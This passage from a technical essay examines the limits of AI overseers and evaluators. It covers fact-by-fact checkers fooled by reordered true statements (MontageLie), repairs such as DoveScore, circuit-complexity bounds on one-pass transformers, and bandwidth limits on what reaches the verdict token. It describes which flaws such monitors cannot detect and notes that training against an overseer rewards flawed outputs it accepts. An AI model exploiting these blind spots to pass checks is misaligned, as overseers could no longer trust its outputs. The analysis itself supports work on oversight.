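Adding the first two gives 2c + h€ + h$ + t€ + t$ > 2θ. Adding the other two shows that the same sum is at most 2θ. This is a contradiction, so no choice of scores works. This is the four-picture proof with currencies in place of strokes. It applies to the mean directly and to the product after taking logarithms. The minimum fails too, because accepting both right versions requires all four scores to be above the threshold, and then the wrong versions also pass.

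The argument assumes that either currency is acceptable. If an outside source showed that the company reports only in euros, separate checks could flag every mention of dollars. The proof also doesn't apply to a single check that depends on both the header and the table. For example, a process reward model whose input includes the header can give the table a low score for using the other currency.

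### True facts in a false text

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found this pattern in biographies of people who share a name. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports both statements, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore although it describes nobody. A biography of "John Hemming" that mixed three people also scored 100%.

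*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, which deliberately tests a similar weakness by presenting true statements in a misleading order. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, and Amy then breaks up with him and goes out with John. The lie puts the date with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

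The benchmark has 1,303 items, 666 from transcripts of television series and 637 from books. Each item pairs a source text, about 4,200 words long on average, with a correct summary of about 260 words. To make the lies, the model gpt-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events. An algorithm then shuffled the list to one of four degrees, measured by the share of event pairs in the wrong order: 80–90% for the easy level, 55–65% for medium, 30–40% for hard and 5–15% for extreme. Next, gpt-4o-mini wrote out the shuffled story one event at a time, with instructions that each new event happened after the previous ones. It also paraphrased every summary and lie with a different narrative technique, such as flashback, so that the order of telling would not reveal which was correct. Annotators checked 200 of the lies. At every level, at least 96% had a changed meaning and at least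 98% kept the original events intact.

The results are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true text scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) defines AUC this way for accepted and rejected papers. A perfect evaluator gets 100%, and one that gives every text the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. AUC needs no threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a low result.

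| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using gpt-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-1 (counts shared words) | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| AlignScore (checks each sentence) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| gpt-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

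FActScore was at chance at every level. The same model did much better when it compared the whole summary with the whole source.

AlignScore's few points above chance probably don't come from detecting the order of events. ROUGE-1 averages 53.96 even though it only counts words and so cannot detect order. The true summaries and the lies must therefore differ slightly in wording, which is plausible because gpt-4o-mini wrote the lies but not the original summaries. The whole-text readers get worse as the shuffling becomes subtler, which is what one would expect if they were following the story, but ROUGE-1 and AlignScore do not.

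All the language models in the test date from 2024 or 2025, and no rerun with 2026 models appears to be public. A current model reading the whole text might score far above 64. FActScore's result depends much less on the model. Even a perfect fact-checker would count every event in the lie as true, so the lie would tie with the correct summary. The tie would break only if the extractor also listed facts such as "the outing came before the violence".

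### Adding comparisons between the pieces

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a repair, adds a check on the order of events. It separates events from descriptive facts such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks each against the source. A language model then sorts the confirmed events twice, once into their order in the source and once into their order in the summary. The score is

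α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

where S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, α is the share of all facts that are events, and S_EO is the share of event pairs that come in the same order in both lists. So S_EO is an average of tests that each depend on two events, which may be far apart in the text.

DoveScore averaged 65.25 on MontageLie, 14.8 points more than FActScore with the same model but only one point more than gpt-4o-mini got by reading the whole text. At the extreme level, DoveScore did slightly worse than gpt-4o-mini, with 57.87 against 58.57. Extreme lies change the order of events only slightly, which helps explain this. Ten events form 45 pairs, and an extreme lie reverses between three and six of them, so a sorter that misplaces three pairs in a true summary gives it the same order score as a lie that reverses three. DoveScore also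 targets the same manipulation that the benchmark uses, so the result doesn't show how it would do on other flaws.

Chiang and Lee fix the namesake problem with D-FActScore, which groups facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page. A biography of Dick Hanley the swimmer then no longer gets credit for describing the other Dick Hanley's death. When human annotators did the grouping, biographies by Llama and Tulu models scored 8% to 16% lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore.

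*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another and combines the estimates into a probability for each fact. In one example, a passage supports a fact with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which leaves the fact with a probability of 0.32. A third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59. These logical relations connect facts to retrieved passages, or passages to each other, but none directly connects two facts in the output. If someone reorders a true story, each event still has its supporting passage, so FactReasoner would probably accept the false version.

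On 157 biographies that people had labelled fact by fact, FactReasoner checked individual facts more accurately than FActScore, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.73 when both used the same Llama model. F1 combines the share of truly supported facts that an evaluator accepts with the share of accepted facts that are truly supported. FactReasoner scored 0.71 when it compared each fact only with the passages retrieved for that fact, and 0.83 when it used the passages retrieved for all the facts. Adding the relations between passages did not improve the score further. On datasets without human labels, FactReasoner's results were similar to those of its competitors.

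PathFinder-PRM is a process reward model that labels consistency separately. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained it to first label each step for mathematical errors and for conflicts with the problem or earlier steps. In a second pass, the model uses both labels to score the step. It scored 67.7 on PRMBench, a test of subtle step errors, compared with 65.5 for the best earlier model of its kind.

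Little of that gain comes from labeling consistency errors separately from math errors. A version with one combined error label scored 67.3 on PRMBench, though the gap was wider on ProcessBench, where the version with separate labels scored 69.5 and the combined version 67.0. Separate labels also beat the combined label on PRMBench's circular-reasoning category, 65.8 to 62.0, but a version with no error labels scored 66.4. Judging errors before assigning a score seems to help overall, but it is not clear that a consistency label makes the model better at comparing distant steps.

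DoveScore compares statements in pairs, which is enough to detect two mismatched currencies or two events in the wrong order. A test that compares a fixed number of statements at a time cannot detect every circular argument, because circular arguments can be of any length.

### What separate checks do well

A single verdict on a whole text can hide how much of it is wrong. Min and colleagues point out that a rule requiring every fact to be supported gives a score of zero both to a biography with two-thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. Single sentences often mix supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of ChatGPT's did in their data. Separate verdicts show a developer which statements to correct, and a person can check any one verdict without rereading the whole text.

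A person can also check the splitting. *VetScore* (2026), an evaluator for veterinary answers, reports a manual check of 120 segments that found problems in 11, most of them minor. Correcting them by hand changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average. Leaving statements whole can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the checker treated a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of them. Exact tools can check some small claims. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, the VeriFin system uses a logic solver to check financial arithmetic against filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

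The audit depends on knowing what counts as one fact, and people disagree about that. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) found that annotators with detailed guidelines still split the same documents differently. For example, "The dog was brown and very tall" might be one fact or two. Short facts tend to omit context they depend on, and including it makes them long. The split also affects the score. A text with one true and one false statement gets 50%, but it gets 75% if the extractor divides the true statement into three facts. *SoK* found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split will preserve a claim's truth. It adds that even a truth-preserving split may lose what a reader would infer from the whole.

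*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on short summaries. Four large models from 2024 had to list the errors in each summary, either by reading the whole summary or by splitting it into facts and checking each one. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of real errors that a model finds with the share of its reported errors that are real. Reading the whole summary and reasoning in writing gave an average F1 of 0.60, against 0.55 for checking fact by fact. Without written reasoning, reading the whole summary did worse than checking fact by fact, with an F1 of 0.46, or 0.54 when the prompt included worked examples.

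The gap between 0.60 and 0.55 comes mostly from one model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.57 on whole summaries and 0.42 fact by fact, while GPT-4o's two scores differed by only 0.01 and Llama did slightly better fact by fact. On average, fact-by-fact checking found fewer of the real errors, 48% against 57%, but a slightly larger share of the errors it reported were real. The texts are so short that the comparison hardly tests flaws that span many pages. But the models that read whole summaries still missed some errors in which correct facts were wrongly combined. In one case, a summary described the research from a space mission as groundbreaking, when the source had used that word for the mission.

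## What a transformer can decide in a single pass

A transformer that reads a whole report can do more than add up separate checks. It can use attention to compare the currency in a table on page 40 with the currency in the header on page 1, and the next layer can use the result. But a one-pass overseer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 40 or 80, however long the text is. Complexity theorists had studied wide, shallow machines of this kind, which they call circuits, for decades before transformers existed.

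### Circuits as a measure of parallel work

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Input bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer, which is also the number of steps the computation takes if all gates work in parallel. A single OR gate with a million inputs can compute in one step whether any of a million bits is 1. With two-input gates, this takes 20 steps, because each step at best halves the number of bits.

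Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so deciding a property for texts of every length takes a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists usually require a simple procedure that builds the circuit for any given length. Without this requirement, the nth circuit could always output whether the nth computer program eventually stops, a question that no algorithm can answer in general.

Four classes of problems matter here. In the first three, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² or n³.

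| Class | What the machine may use | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | adding two numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | deciding whether most bits are 1 |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | finding the value of a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) |
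| L | any number of steps, but memory for only a fixed number of positions in the input | deciding whether a network of two-way links connects two points |

Minsky and Papert's two-pointer algorithm for connectedness belongs to L, because it remembers just two positions.

Adding constant 0s or 1s to the inputs of a majority gate turns it into a test for "at least k ones", for any k. An input has exactly k ones if it has at least k but not at least k + 1, and parity is the OR of these "exactly k" tests over all odd k. Parity is therefore in TC0, by much the same counting method that Gamba's machines use to compute it.

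Each class in the table contains the ones above it, and all of them lie within P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0 by showing that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. Nobody has proved that any of the later classes is larger than TC0. As Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026, even TC0 = P remains possible.

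The examples for NC1 and L are also complete for their classes, which means that a simple translation turns any other problem in the class into that class's example. If TC0 circuits could solve the connection problem, they could solve everything in L, and TC0 would equal L.

### From attention to gates

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can do everything a transformer does in one pass, provided its numbers have limited precision. They allow each number a constant multiple of log n bits for a text of n tokens. With a million tokens, log n is about 20, enough bits to write down any token's position. The simulation goes through the machine part by part:

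1. The circuit turns each token and its position into a vector, which is a small lookup.
2. For every pair of positions, it computes the attention score with a fixed number of multiplications and additions. There are n² pairs, and separate groups of gates handle them all at once.
3. It computes the exponential of each score from the first terms of a power series.
4. For each position, it adds up n weighted vectors and divides by the sum of the weights. Adding n numbers involves counting, so this step needs majority gates.
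5. It applies the small network at each position, which is again a fixed amount of arithmetic.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for each layer and compares the final number with the threshold.

Each step takes a fixed circuit depth, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper. If each layer needed a depth of 30, for example, 40 layers would need 1,200, whether the text had a thousand tokens or a billion.

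Merrill and Sabharwal call this a parallelism tradeoff. Developers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because the hardware processes all positions at once, but this parallelism also keeps the equivalent circuit shallow. They expect any equally parallel architecture to have similar limits. They also suggest, without evidence, that the restriction might help learning by leaving fewer functions to choose from.

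The limit remains even when rounding is reduced or removed. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that the simulation still works if each number has polynomially many bits, such as n². It also works for an idealised transformer that uses exact fractions and whose attention averages over the positions with the highest score.

Lowering a transformer's precision to a fixed number of bits weakens it to AC0, because attention spread evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero for large n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) calculate in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that a standard 16-bit format can represent an even spread over roughly 67 million tokens, but an eight-bit format only over about 2,000. At the lengths people use today, 16-bit hardware therefore behaves more like a transformer with log n bits of precision.

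### The same limit as a sentence of logic

TC0 can also be described in logic, which makes it easier to see what kind of question an overseer can answer. The logic can refer to positions in the text, the token at each position, the order of positions and the binary digits of a position's number. It combines these facts using "and", "or", "not" and three quantifiers: "for all positions", "there is a position" and "for at least half of the positions". Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every transformer with log n bits of precision, there is a sentence in this logic that is true of exactly the texts that the transformer accepts. The sentence may be very long, but its length doesn't depend on the length of the text.

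Here is a sentence that is true if "dollars" appears somewhere after "euros":

∃i ∃j (euros(i) and dollars(j) and i < j)

Comparing two words takes two quantifiers, however far apart the words are. The mismatched currencies that separate checks missed are therefore easy to express, as is any flaw that can be found by comparing a fixed number of places. Parity can also be expressed, because the "half of the positions" quantifier can be used to state that exactly k positions hold a 1, and the sentence can then test the last binary digit of k, which shows whether k is odd.

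Chains are different. A sentence can state that A leads to B in at most two links by asking for a point between them:

A → B or ∃k (A → k and k → B)

Applying the same trick to each half covers four links, and applying it again covers eight. Each doubling adds another layer of quantifiers, so a fixed sentence of this form covers chains only up to a fixed length. A sentence of another form might cover chains of every length, but only if TC0 equals L.

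The theorem shows that every transformer has an equivalent sentence in the logic, but not the converse, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences have no equivalent transformer. They also derive from the theorem that a transformer's whole computation reduces to one division, because whole-number division is among the hardest problems the logic can express. Simple rules turn any text into two whole numbers, and a single binary digit of their quotient gives the transformer's verdict.

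### Which checks the bound rules out

Suppose an argument starts from two assumptions, A and B, and each later step cites exactly one earlier line. A reader can decide whether the final theorem rests on A or B by following the citations back from the theorem to an assumption. This only requires remembering the current line, so the problem is in L. It is also complete for L, even though the citations only run backward and so can't be circular. If TC0 differs from L, then no one-pass overseer answers correctly for arguments of every length.

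If steps can cite several lines, checking whether one line depends on another means deciding whether a path of one-way arrows connects them. This problem is complete for NL, a class at least as large as L in which the machine may also guess which arrow to follow. If a statement can have several alternative derivations, each from several premises, deciding whether the conclusion follows becomes Horn satisfiability, which is complete for P, a class at least as large as NL.

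| Question about a text | Out of reach in one pass if |
|---|---|
| Do most lines have some feature? Is their number odd? Do the brackets match? | not ruled out |
| Is a nested true-or-false formula true? | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Does the theorem rest on A, with one citation per step? | TC0 ≠ L |
| Does the theorem rest on A, with several citations per step? | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Does the conclusion follow, with alternative derivations from several premises? | TC0 ≠ P |

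The assumptions become safer further down the table. If TC0 equalled P, it would also equal every class in between, including L, so if TC0 differs from L, it must also differ from P.

A transformer may fail to learn a property that is in TC0. For example, parity is in TC0, but small transformers failed to learn it in experiments by Altabaa and colleagues.

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* contains one negative result that does not depend on a conjecture. No transformer with log n bits of precision can compute the permanent of a table of 0s and 1s in one pass. The permanent counts, for example, the ways to give each of n workers one of n jobs when each worker can do only some of them. Overseers rarely need to compute a permanent, but they have to trace dependence through an argument whenever they check a proof.

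### Whether 2026 settled any of these conjectures

AI systems proved so many results in theoretical computer science in 2026 that an old list of open problems is no longer reliable. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of what an internal OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, lists 40 families of theory results. One of them is L = RL = BPL, which means that randomness doesn't let machines with very little memory solve more problems. None of the titles describes a separation of TC0 from NC1, L or P.

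In late November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. Their proofs show that a circuit using only addition and multiplication needs more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not carry over to circuits of logic gates, because circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker and the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

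The proven lower bounds for circuits of threshold gates, which generalise majority gates, are still far weaker than the conjectures. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) gave the first proof that some problem needs more than quadratically many of these gates at depth two. Proving that connectivity needs more than polynomially many gates would require a lower bound that exceeds every power of n, at every fixed depth.

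P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), in which Fortnow writes that he does not expect to live to see a proof. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle what overseers can decide in a single pass, because TC0 could still equal P.

The conjectures could also be false. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. If TC0 equaled L, the circuit bound would not rule out tracing single citations in one pass.

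### A limit that needs no conjecture

A document might end with an invoice that lists a customer type, a year, a region and a rate. Table A gives a tariff class for each customer type, table B gives a discount band for each combination of class and year, and table C gives a rate for each combination of band and region. The tables appear before the invoice in the order C, B, A. To check the invoice's rate, an overseer has to make three lookups in sequence. The first uses the customer type, and each of the other two uses the previous result and another item from the invoice.

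*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies chains of L such lookups, called L-sequential function composition. Its result concerns decoders, the usual kind of transformer, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The tables come before the invoice, so no position in a table can access the year or the region. Only the positions at the end can combine the invoice with the tables, and each lookup after the first depends on the result of the previous one.

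Let H be the number of attention heads in a layer (the separate attention operations that run side by side), d the size of the vectors each head handles and p the number of bits per number. Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers cannot do L-fold composition on texts of n tokens if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

The proof goes layer by layer, using a limit on how many bits attention can carry. After each layer, a large set of possible earlier tables remains indistinguishable at the later positions. After the last layer, this set still contains tables with different correct answers, but the overseer must give the same answer for all of them.

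A decoder with one more layer, L + 1 in total, can do L-fold composition with a width that grows only as a power of log n. In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole text, so the positions in a table can take the invoice into account and join links in pairs. A number of layers proportional to log L is then enough.

The one-way attention also makes the proof possible. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable limit for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits. TC0 ≠ L remains a conjecture because no one has made such a breakthrough.

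The theorem has no force at realistic sizes. With two layers, the exponent is 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. For a million tokens, the right-hand side is

1,000,000^(1/256) ≈ 1.06

A decoder with 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has H · d · p = 65,536. If it had just two layers, the theorem would apply only to texts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Each further layer multiplies that exponent by 16.

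In principle, however, the theorem proves something that the circuit bound leaves to conjecture, that no decoder with fixed weights can represent the general task of following lookup chains of arbitrary length in one pass. For such a decoder, the left-hand side grows at most as fast as log n and the right-hand side eventually overtakes it, so on long enough texts the decoder fails at some chain with as many lookups as it has layers. The limit also applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rate is correct. If a decoder could answer any such question about the final entry, about log n copies of it side by side could each report one binary digit of the entry, which would add only a factor of log n to the left-hand side.

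### Connectivity with a few more layers

Both limits apply to transformers whose number of layers stays fixed as the text grows. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that a transformer can solve graph connectivity if its number of layers grows with log n, where n is now the number of points in the graph. Their transformer repeats a block of two layers, and each repetition doubles the length of the paths it has found.

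The machine keeps a table with an entry for every pair of points (i, j). At the start, the entry is 1 if i equals j or an arrow leads from i to j. In each round, the machine sets the entry for (i, j) to 1 if, for some point k, the entries for (i, k) and (k, j) are both 1. The table covers paths of up to two arrows after one round, four after two rounds, and eight after three.

A sound version of the earlier ten-step proof has 11 points, counting the premise. The path from the premise to step 10 has ten links, so the machine finds it in the fourth round, for example by joining the eight links from the premise to step 8 with the two from step 8 to step 10. In the circular version, the premise leads only to steps 1 and 2, so further rounds add nothing to the premise's row of the table, and the entry for the premise and step 10 stays at 0.

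Before the repetitions start, 17 layers work out which pair or triple of points each position stands for and fill in the first table. One more layer at the end reads off the answer. A model with d layers can therefore handle n points if

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d

where the brackets mean rounding up. Merrill and Sabharwal simplify this to a limit of 2^((d−20)/2) points, which gives 1,024 points for 40 layers. The exact condition allows 2,048.

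Each round has to test every combination of i, k and j, and the construction gives each combination its own position in the text. It therefore adds n³ filler tokens, called padding, to give the model places to compute. For 1,024 points, this comes to about 1.07 billion padding tokens, plus the million tokens that describe the graph. The 11-point proof needs only 1,331 padding tokens and 26 layers. A window of a million tokens has room for 99 points, for which 32 layers are enough. An 80-layer model has enough depth for about two billion points, so it would run out of space long before it ran out of depth.

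The construction also requires conditions that present-day overseers don't meet. Some attention heads must be able to attend to the whole text instead of only the earlier part. The graph must also be given as a table of 0s and 1s, whereas an overseer reading a proof must first work out from the prose which statement supports which.

### What padding and width can replace

Extra layers help much more here than extra width. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* also shows that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its vector size or amount of padding grows polynomially with the length of the text. So if TC0 differs from L, a fixed-depth model could solve connectivity at every length only if its width grew faster than polynomially. In training experiments on a related task, tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, the length that models could handle also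 grew roughly exponentially with depth.

Padding is still useful at fixed depth. Attention compares about n² pairs of positions in each layer, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates, so a transformer without padding may be too small to compute everything in TC0. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that polynomial padding removes this limit. Padded transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if they have at least log n bits of precision, and exactly those in AC0 if the number of bits is fixed.

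Svete and colleagues found that these results hold for both softmax attention, the usual kind, and the idealised kind that averages over the highest-scoring positions. Wider vectors and precision beyond log n bits do not change which problems the padded transformer can solve, but repeating layers adds power. If the number of repetitions grows as log n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC1, which include connectivity. TC1 is the version of TC0 whose depth grows with log n.

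Transformers whose depth grows as log n, or as any fixed power of log n, still cannot decide Horn satisfiability unless circuits that shallow can solve every problem in P, which another conjecture rules out. An overseer of this kind could trace a dependence through an argument of any length, but if the conjecture holds, it could not always decide whether a conclusion follows when there are many interlinked alternative derivations.

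### How close a deep overseer comes to the limit

A decoder can do some checks without padding or attention to the whole text. One example is tracing the argument described earlier, in which each step cites exactly one earlier line. The position for each step first stores the line that step cites. In each round, it looks up the stored line and replaces its own entry with the entry stored there. Its entry points two links back after one round, four after two, and eight after three, so ten rounds cover a chain of 1,024 steps and twenty cover more than a million. One-way attention is enough because every lookup goes backward. A deep overseer could therefore contain weights that trace every such chain in any document it is likely to receive, though the same weights would fail on some much longer chain if TC0 differs from L.

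No such shortcut is known for arguments with several citations per step. The theorems don't determine whether an ordinary 40-layer decoder, without padding, could correctly judge every argument of a thousand steps. The construction with padding uses a billion extra tokens, and the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies only to impossibly long texts.

An overseer that cannot represent a property might still correctly judge nearly every text it is given. How much this helps depends on where the texts come from. If a developer trains a model against the overseer's score, the training rewards any flawed output that the overseer accepts, including kinds that are rare in ordinary writing.

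## How much of an output can reach the token that gives the verdict

A decoder computes its verdict at the last position, so everything that matters in an output has to reach that position. Earlier positions can't take later text into account. If a report lists the managers of 500 projects and ends with a claim about one of them, the decoder processes the whole list before it reaches the claim. Several papers therefore study how many bits must reach the last position, whereas circuit bounds such as TC0 concern the number of steps.

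### Two lookups in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, study a single attention layer that has to combine two lists. In their example, the prompt gives each person's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), then each person's profession, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has to find John's mother before it can look up her profession, but it performs all its lookups at once.

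The proof involves three people. Grace has the list of n mothers, Faye has the list of n professions, and Xavier has the name John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace only needs to send the name of John's mother, "Helen". Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so her message must let him work out anyone's. With n possible professions there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message. Those lists differ for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier gives the wrong answer for one of the lists.

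An attention layer works under the same restriction. The output of each head at John's position is a weighted average, which one can write as

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

Here F, G and X are the weighted sums of the vectors from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's parts of the prompt, and F′, G′ and X′ are the sums of the weights. The whole list of professions therefore contributes only F, which consists of d numbers, and F′, which is one number. With H heads and p bits per number, the layer must get some questions wrong if

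H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

For 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left-hand side is 66,048, so the bound applies from about 5,300 people. Peng and colleagues also show that for random lists the error rate is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the number of missing bits. For 10,000 people, that is about 17%. If the second list only records whether each person has a licence, Faye needs n bits, and the same argument applies from about 66,000 people.

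These sizes are realistic, but real overseers have dozens of layers, and a second layer can use the name that the first one found. The theorem of Chen and colleagues on longer chains of lookups extends the argument to more layers, but only for unrealistically long texts. However, the bound overestimates what a single layer can do. Peng and colleagues point out that the proof lets the three people encode their messages in any way, while attention can only send sums, which are a poor way to encode a list.

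### A summary and a few attended tokens

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, leave out the layers and consider only how much information must cross each point in the text. Their model is called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Cut a text after any token, so that it has a prefix and a suffix. Three functions then produce the answer:

1. The first function reads only the prefix and writes a summary of a bits.
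2. The second decides for each prefix token whether to pass it on. It can use the whole suffix and the token's content and position, but not the other prefix tokens. At most b tokens get through. If it selects more, the answer must be right whichever b of them arrive.
3. The third receives the summary, the b tokens, the suffix and the position of the cut, and gives the answer.

The answer must be right for every text and every cut. Only a and b are limited, not what the three functions can compute. A problem is "BAPO-easy" if some fixed a and b are enough for texts of every length, and "BAPO-hard" otherwise.

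Parity is easy because the summary only has to record whether the prefix contains an odd or even number of ones. Checking that two lists are identical takes one bit and one token. If the cut falls between the lists, the second function can pass on any item that differs from its counterpart, which is enough to show that the lists differ. If the cut falls inside the second list, the prefix contains both items of some pairs, and the bit records whether any of those pairs differ.

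The examples of checks in this table are illustrations of the problems that Schnabel and colleagues classified.

| Problem | A check of this kind | Bandwidth that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | | |
| Lookup | Does line 12 contain the date that the last line quotes? | 1 token |
| Equality | Does the appendix repeat the original list exactly? | 1 bit and 1 token |
| Disjointness | Do two calendars avoid booking the same room on the same day? | 1 bit and 1 token |
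| Pair matching | Does an earlier entry exactly cancel the last one? | 1 token |
| Regular languages | Does a program always close one file before opening the next? | log₂ q bits, rounded up, for a rule with q states |
| **Hard** | | |
| Reachability | Does a chain of steps lead from the premise to the conclusion? | nothing much better known than the whole prefix |
| Majority | Are most of these reviews positive? | log₂ n bits, rounded up |
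| Triple matching | Do two earlier entries together cancel the last one? | nothing much better known than the whole prefix |
| Unique item | Does some name appear only once in the program? | 2 bits per possible item |
| Set difference | Does the answer omit something on the list of requirements? | 1 bit per possible item |

The last two problems get harder as the number of possible items grows, not as the text gets longer.

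Pair matching is easy because the second function can compare each earlier entry with the last one. For triple matching it would have to consider two earlier entries together, which it can't do. Finding a contradiction between two statements is also easy in this model. If both statements are in the prefix, one bit of the summary can record the contradiction, and if the cut separates them, the second function can pass the earlier one along. So the model treats comparing two distant statements as easy and following a chain of them as hard, but it ignores the work of searching through all the pairs, which a real overseer has to do.

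### Why a fixed summary runs out

Suppose an overseer must decide whether more than half of eight reviews are positive, and the cut falls after the fourth. The prefix can contain 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 positive reviews. A two-bit summary has only four possible values, so at least two of these five counts must share one, say 1 and 3. If two of the last four reviews are positive, the totals are 3 out of 8 and 5 out of 8, so the correct verdicts differ. But the third function receives the same summary and the same suffix in both cases, so it gives the same verdict. A longer summary has the same problem on longer outputs, because a summary of *a* bits can't distinguish all the counts once the prefix contains 2^*a* reviews.

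The machine could still tell the two texts apart if an attended token revealed a review that differs between them. To prevent this, the proof adds many reviews that both texts share, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones so that the majority doesn't change. Whether the second function selects a token depends only on that token, its position and the suffix. For each suffix in the argument, one can therefore find the positions the function would select and put shared reviews there. Each suffix uses at most b positions, so a long enough text has room for them all. In the worst case, every selected token is then the same in both texts.

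In a reachability problem, an overseer might read ten chains of reasoning side by side, then a last line claiming that a certain conclusion follows from a certain assumption. Rearranging the arrows that link the steps at a single stage can connect the ten assumptions to the ten conclusions in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Before reading the last line, the overseer needs a summary that distinguishes all of these, which takes 22 bits, and the number grows without limit as chains are added. If the claim came first and the arrows followed in order, the overseer would only need to remember where one path had reached and where it should end, which takes 8 bits. This suggests putting the question before the text when an overseer has to check one specific claim.

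Schnabel and colleagues show that reachability, majority and triple matching all remain hard even if the machine can attend any fixed number of times in succession and rank tokens by a score. These changes do help with some other tasks, such as repeatedly finding the previous occurrence of a token and moving to the token after that occurrence.

### Tests on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini

Schnabel and colleagues tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The models had to answer in a fixed format without writing out any reasoning. Each problem came in sizes of 6, 50, 100 and 200, with 100 examples per size. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the yes-or-no problems.

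On reachability, majority and triple matching, accuracy was low or fell quickly with size, and at size 200 even the larger models did no better than guessing. On lookup, equality and pair matching, most models did well at every size, though pair matching was the hardest of the three.

Other results fit the theory less well. The models did poorly on disjointness, which should be easy. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble lining up positions in two long rows of zeros and ones, so they also tried a version with lists of numbers. Accuracy on unique items and set difference fell less sharply than on the other hard problems, perhaps because a trained model's vocabulary is fixed and only the lists grew.

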